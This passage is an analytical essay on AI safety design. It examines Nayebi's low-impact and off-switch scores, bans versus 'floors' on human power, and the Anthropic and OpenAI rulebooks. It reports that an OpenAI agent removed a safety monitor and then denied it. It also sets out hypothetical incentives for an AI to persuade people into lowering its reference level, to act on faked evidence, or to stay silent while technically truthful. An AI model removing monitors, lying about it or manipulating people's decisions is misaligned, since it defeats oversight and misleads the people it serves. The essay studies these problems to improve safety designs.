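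The low-impact score is a symmetric penalty adapted to an AI that cannot observe everything. Such an AI has a belief, meaning a probability for each state the world might be in. It also has $k$ auxiliary functions, each of which rates states from 0 to 1. The AI compares the average rating under its belief before the move with the average afterwards:

$$\text{impact}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[u_i]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[u_i]\,\bigr|$$

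The reference is therefore the AI's belief just before it acts, as if the world would otherwise stay the same. If a pipe bursts during the same step, the flood counts toward the AI's impact.

Strict priority makes the symmetric penalty's treatment of gains more severe. Suppose there are 16 auxiliary functions, each of which measures whether a person can reach a particular room. Opening a door to eight new rooms has an impact of 0.5, which at a weight of 21 reduces the AI's score by 10.5 points, while the task can change the score by only 2. The person's approval doesn't reduce this penalty. A penalty that counted only decreases would allow the AI to open the door, and the same weights should still give that penalty priority over the task, because its score has the same limits.

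The off-switch score is symmetric too, so an AI would lose as much for repairing a broken switch as for breaking a working one. But as Nayebi defines it, the score doesn't detect a broken switch, because every state that follows a person's order to shut down counts as "off", whatever the AI is doing. A designer would need to define "off" independently of the order.

Nayebi's first theorem covers a single round in which the AI can act, wait for approval or shut itself off. It states that an AI with these scores always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps its impact at zero, and only then considers the task. A second theorem allows for scores the AI has learned imperfectly, and the chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors. To show that people also benefit, Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

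The third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to helpers that inherit the same five scores, but it has a very demanding assumption. Each safety score has a margin, which is how far its weight exceeds what the lower scores could add up to. Every margin must be larger than

$$\frac{2\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}\times(\text{sum of the weights})$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the task's weight is multiplied by its highest possible score. The margin for low impact is always smaller than that score's own weight. Nayebi's other conditions make the sum of the weights at least 4.5 times as large as that weight. The assumption can therefore hold only if $9\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, which means a discount factor below 0.1. Larger weights don't help, because the required margin grows with them.

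An AI with such a discount factor counts the next step less than a tenth as much as the present one. At $\gamma=0.99$, the required margin would be 198 times the sum of the weights. The theorem's guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is narrower still, because it requires the highest possible task score at every step and no errors. Nayebi's design is therefore well supported for single decisions, but the theorems establish almost nothing about an AI that plans ahead.

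Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an AI that somebody has tampered with will ever break these rules, though it is feasible to check whether it will break them within a fixed number of steps.

### Banning acts instead of guarding a level

Developers of current AI models mostly write rules about what a model may do, without specifying a level of human power for it to maintain. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution, a document that describes how it wants its model Claude to behave and that it uses in training. Most of it explains how to weigh competing considerations, but it also contains a few "hard constraints". Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reported that one requirement is not to "kill or disempower" humanity.

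In Anthropic's summary, hard constraints cover high-stakes behaviors in which Claude "should never engage". That wording limits what Claude itself does, but it doesn't settle whether Claude also has a duty to stop others from disempowering people.

In the simplest form of such a rule, the AI discards every forbidden act and then chooses the remaining one that is best for its task. A floor discards actions based on the level of power they lead to, regardless of who caused the loss. The difference matters when the AI could prevent a large loss by causing a smaller one. Suppose it believes that another system is about to take 6 bits of power from every resident of a town, and it can prevent this only by taking 1 bit from each resident itself. If the chance that the threat is real is $p$, the expected loss per resident is $6p$ bits if the AI does nothing and 1 bit if it acts. A soft floor with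 the starting-state reference favors acting whenever $p$ is above one in six, while under a ban on the act the AI refuses at any probability. Under the soft floor, anyone who can fake the evidence could therefore get the AI to disempower the town.

An AI can also always obey a ban during a decline by doing nothing, which is not true of a hard floor. OpenAI (2025) uses this advantage in its Model Spec, the public rulebook for its models. The highest-ranking rules in the October 2025 version are "mostly prohibitive", and a model should default to inaction when two of them conflict. Inaction is a sensible default for a chatbot, but not for an AI that runs a hospital's ventilators.

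The 2025 Model Spec also has red lines, including a commitment that OpenAI will not allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. This commitment covers OpenAI's own conduct as well as its models', but it applies only to uses of those models and sets no level of autonomy or participation to maintain.

The current version dates from October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the rules around five values, including human agency. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the red lines are unchanged, but under a new section the model should support people's efforts to oversee, correct and shut it down, and flag evidence that oversight has failed. These are duties to act, although reporting a problem is much less than preventing it. Another new rule forbids the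 model to get around a restriction by delegating the work, which addresses the problem of the helper. However, users can now override the rule about controlling side effects.

A duty to keep humanity's power above some level would require far more judgment. The AI would have to assess how every law, merger and election affects what people can do, and perhaps intervene. OpenAI has a related reason for not training its models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. If it did, the company would be ruling on moral questions at a very broad level.

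A ban does nothing about losses from other causes. In the shrinking town, an idle AI complies with the ban however far the residents' power falls. Different AIs can also each make a small contribution without breaking the ban, since no single act would amount to disempowering humanity. Because its threshold is so high, the ban needs other rules alongside it to cover an AI that takes one bit of empowerment from each of a hundred people.

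A written ban is also less certain to be followed than a constraint in a planning program. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. A week before updating the Model Spec, OpenAI said that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

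### Letting people revise the reference

A floor could distinguish the losses people choose from those that happen to them if people's own decisions moved the reference. It would begin at the starting state and change only when people decide to change it:

$$\text{new reference}=\text{old reference}+\text{change in power that people have chosen}$$

Suppose the residents of a town start with 3 bits of power each. If they sign the binding treaty with their neighbors, their power and the reference both fall to 2 bits, so the AI has no reason to undermine the treaty. If they open the legal advice centre instead, both rise to 4 bits, and the floor protects the added bit from the AI. If employers leave, the residents' power falls but the reference doesn't, so the AI still has a reason to help. None of the three standard references handles all of these cases.

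But this also gives the AI a reason to influence what people decide. Suppose a job would permanently take one bit from a resident. With $\lambda=10$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties add up to 1,000 points. If the AI first persuades the resident to accept the loss, the reference falls and the penalty disappears, which saves the AI up to 1,000 points. Persuasion would save nothing if the reference were fixed. The AI also has a reason to talk residents out of raising the reference after a gain, because a lower floor leaves it more freedom.

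One way to remove this incentive is to make the AI judge every plan by the reference in force today, even if it expects the reference to change. A plan to persuade the resident and then take the bit would still incur all 1,000 points, so persuasion would gain the AI nothing. Once people have made a decision, the AI would use the new reference for its next plan. But it could not prepare for decisions it can predict. If the residents were certain to vote next month to replace a bridge, the AI could not begin dismantling the old one until after the vote.

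OpenAI's current rules are similar for individual requests. Under the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out consequences a user has overlooked, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's decision as a decision already made. Applied to a revisable floor, this means only an actual decision changes the reference level.

Judging plans by today's reference removes the reward for changing people's minds, but the AI may still change them for other reasons. Its training may have favored answers that people like, or its task may be to sell them something. Counting only the decisions people would have made without the AI does not solve this, because it brings back the no-action reference, which relies on a town that becomes more hypothetical over time. A more practical rule would require extra checks before the reference falls, such as a waiting period and advice from someone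 who does not rely on the same AI. Raising the reference could require fewer checks, since a mistake there makes the AI too cautious instead of too free.

Honest advice can still steer a decision by leaving things out. Under Nayebi's truthfulness score, an AI that says nothing gets the full +1, because none of its statements is false. An AI that knows a better route for the sea wall could therefore keep quiet while the residents vote to accept a lower reference. For their consent to mean much, the AI would also need a duty to tell them anything it knows that could change their vote.
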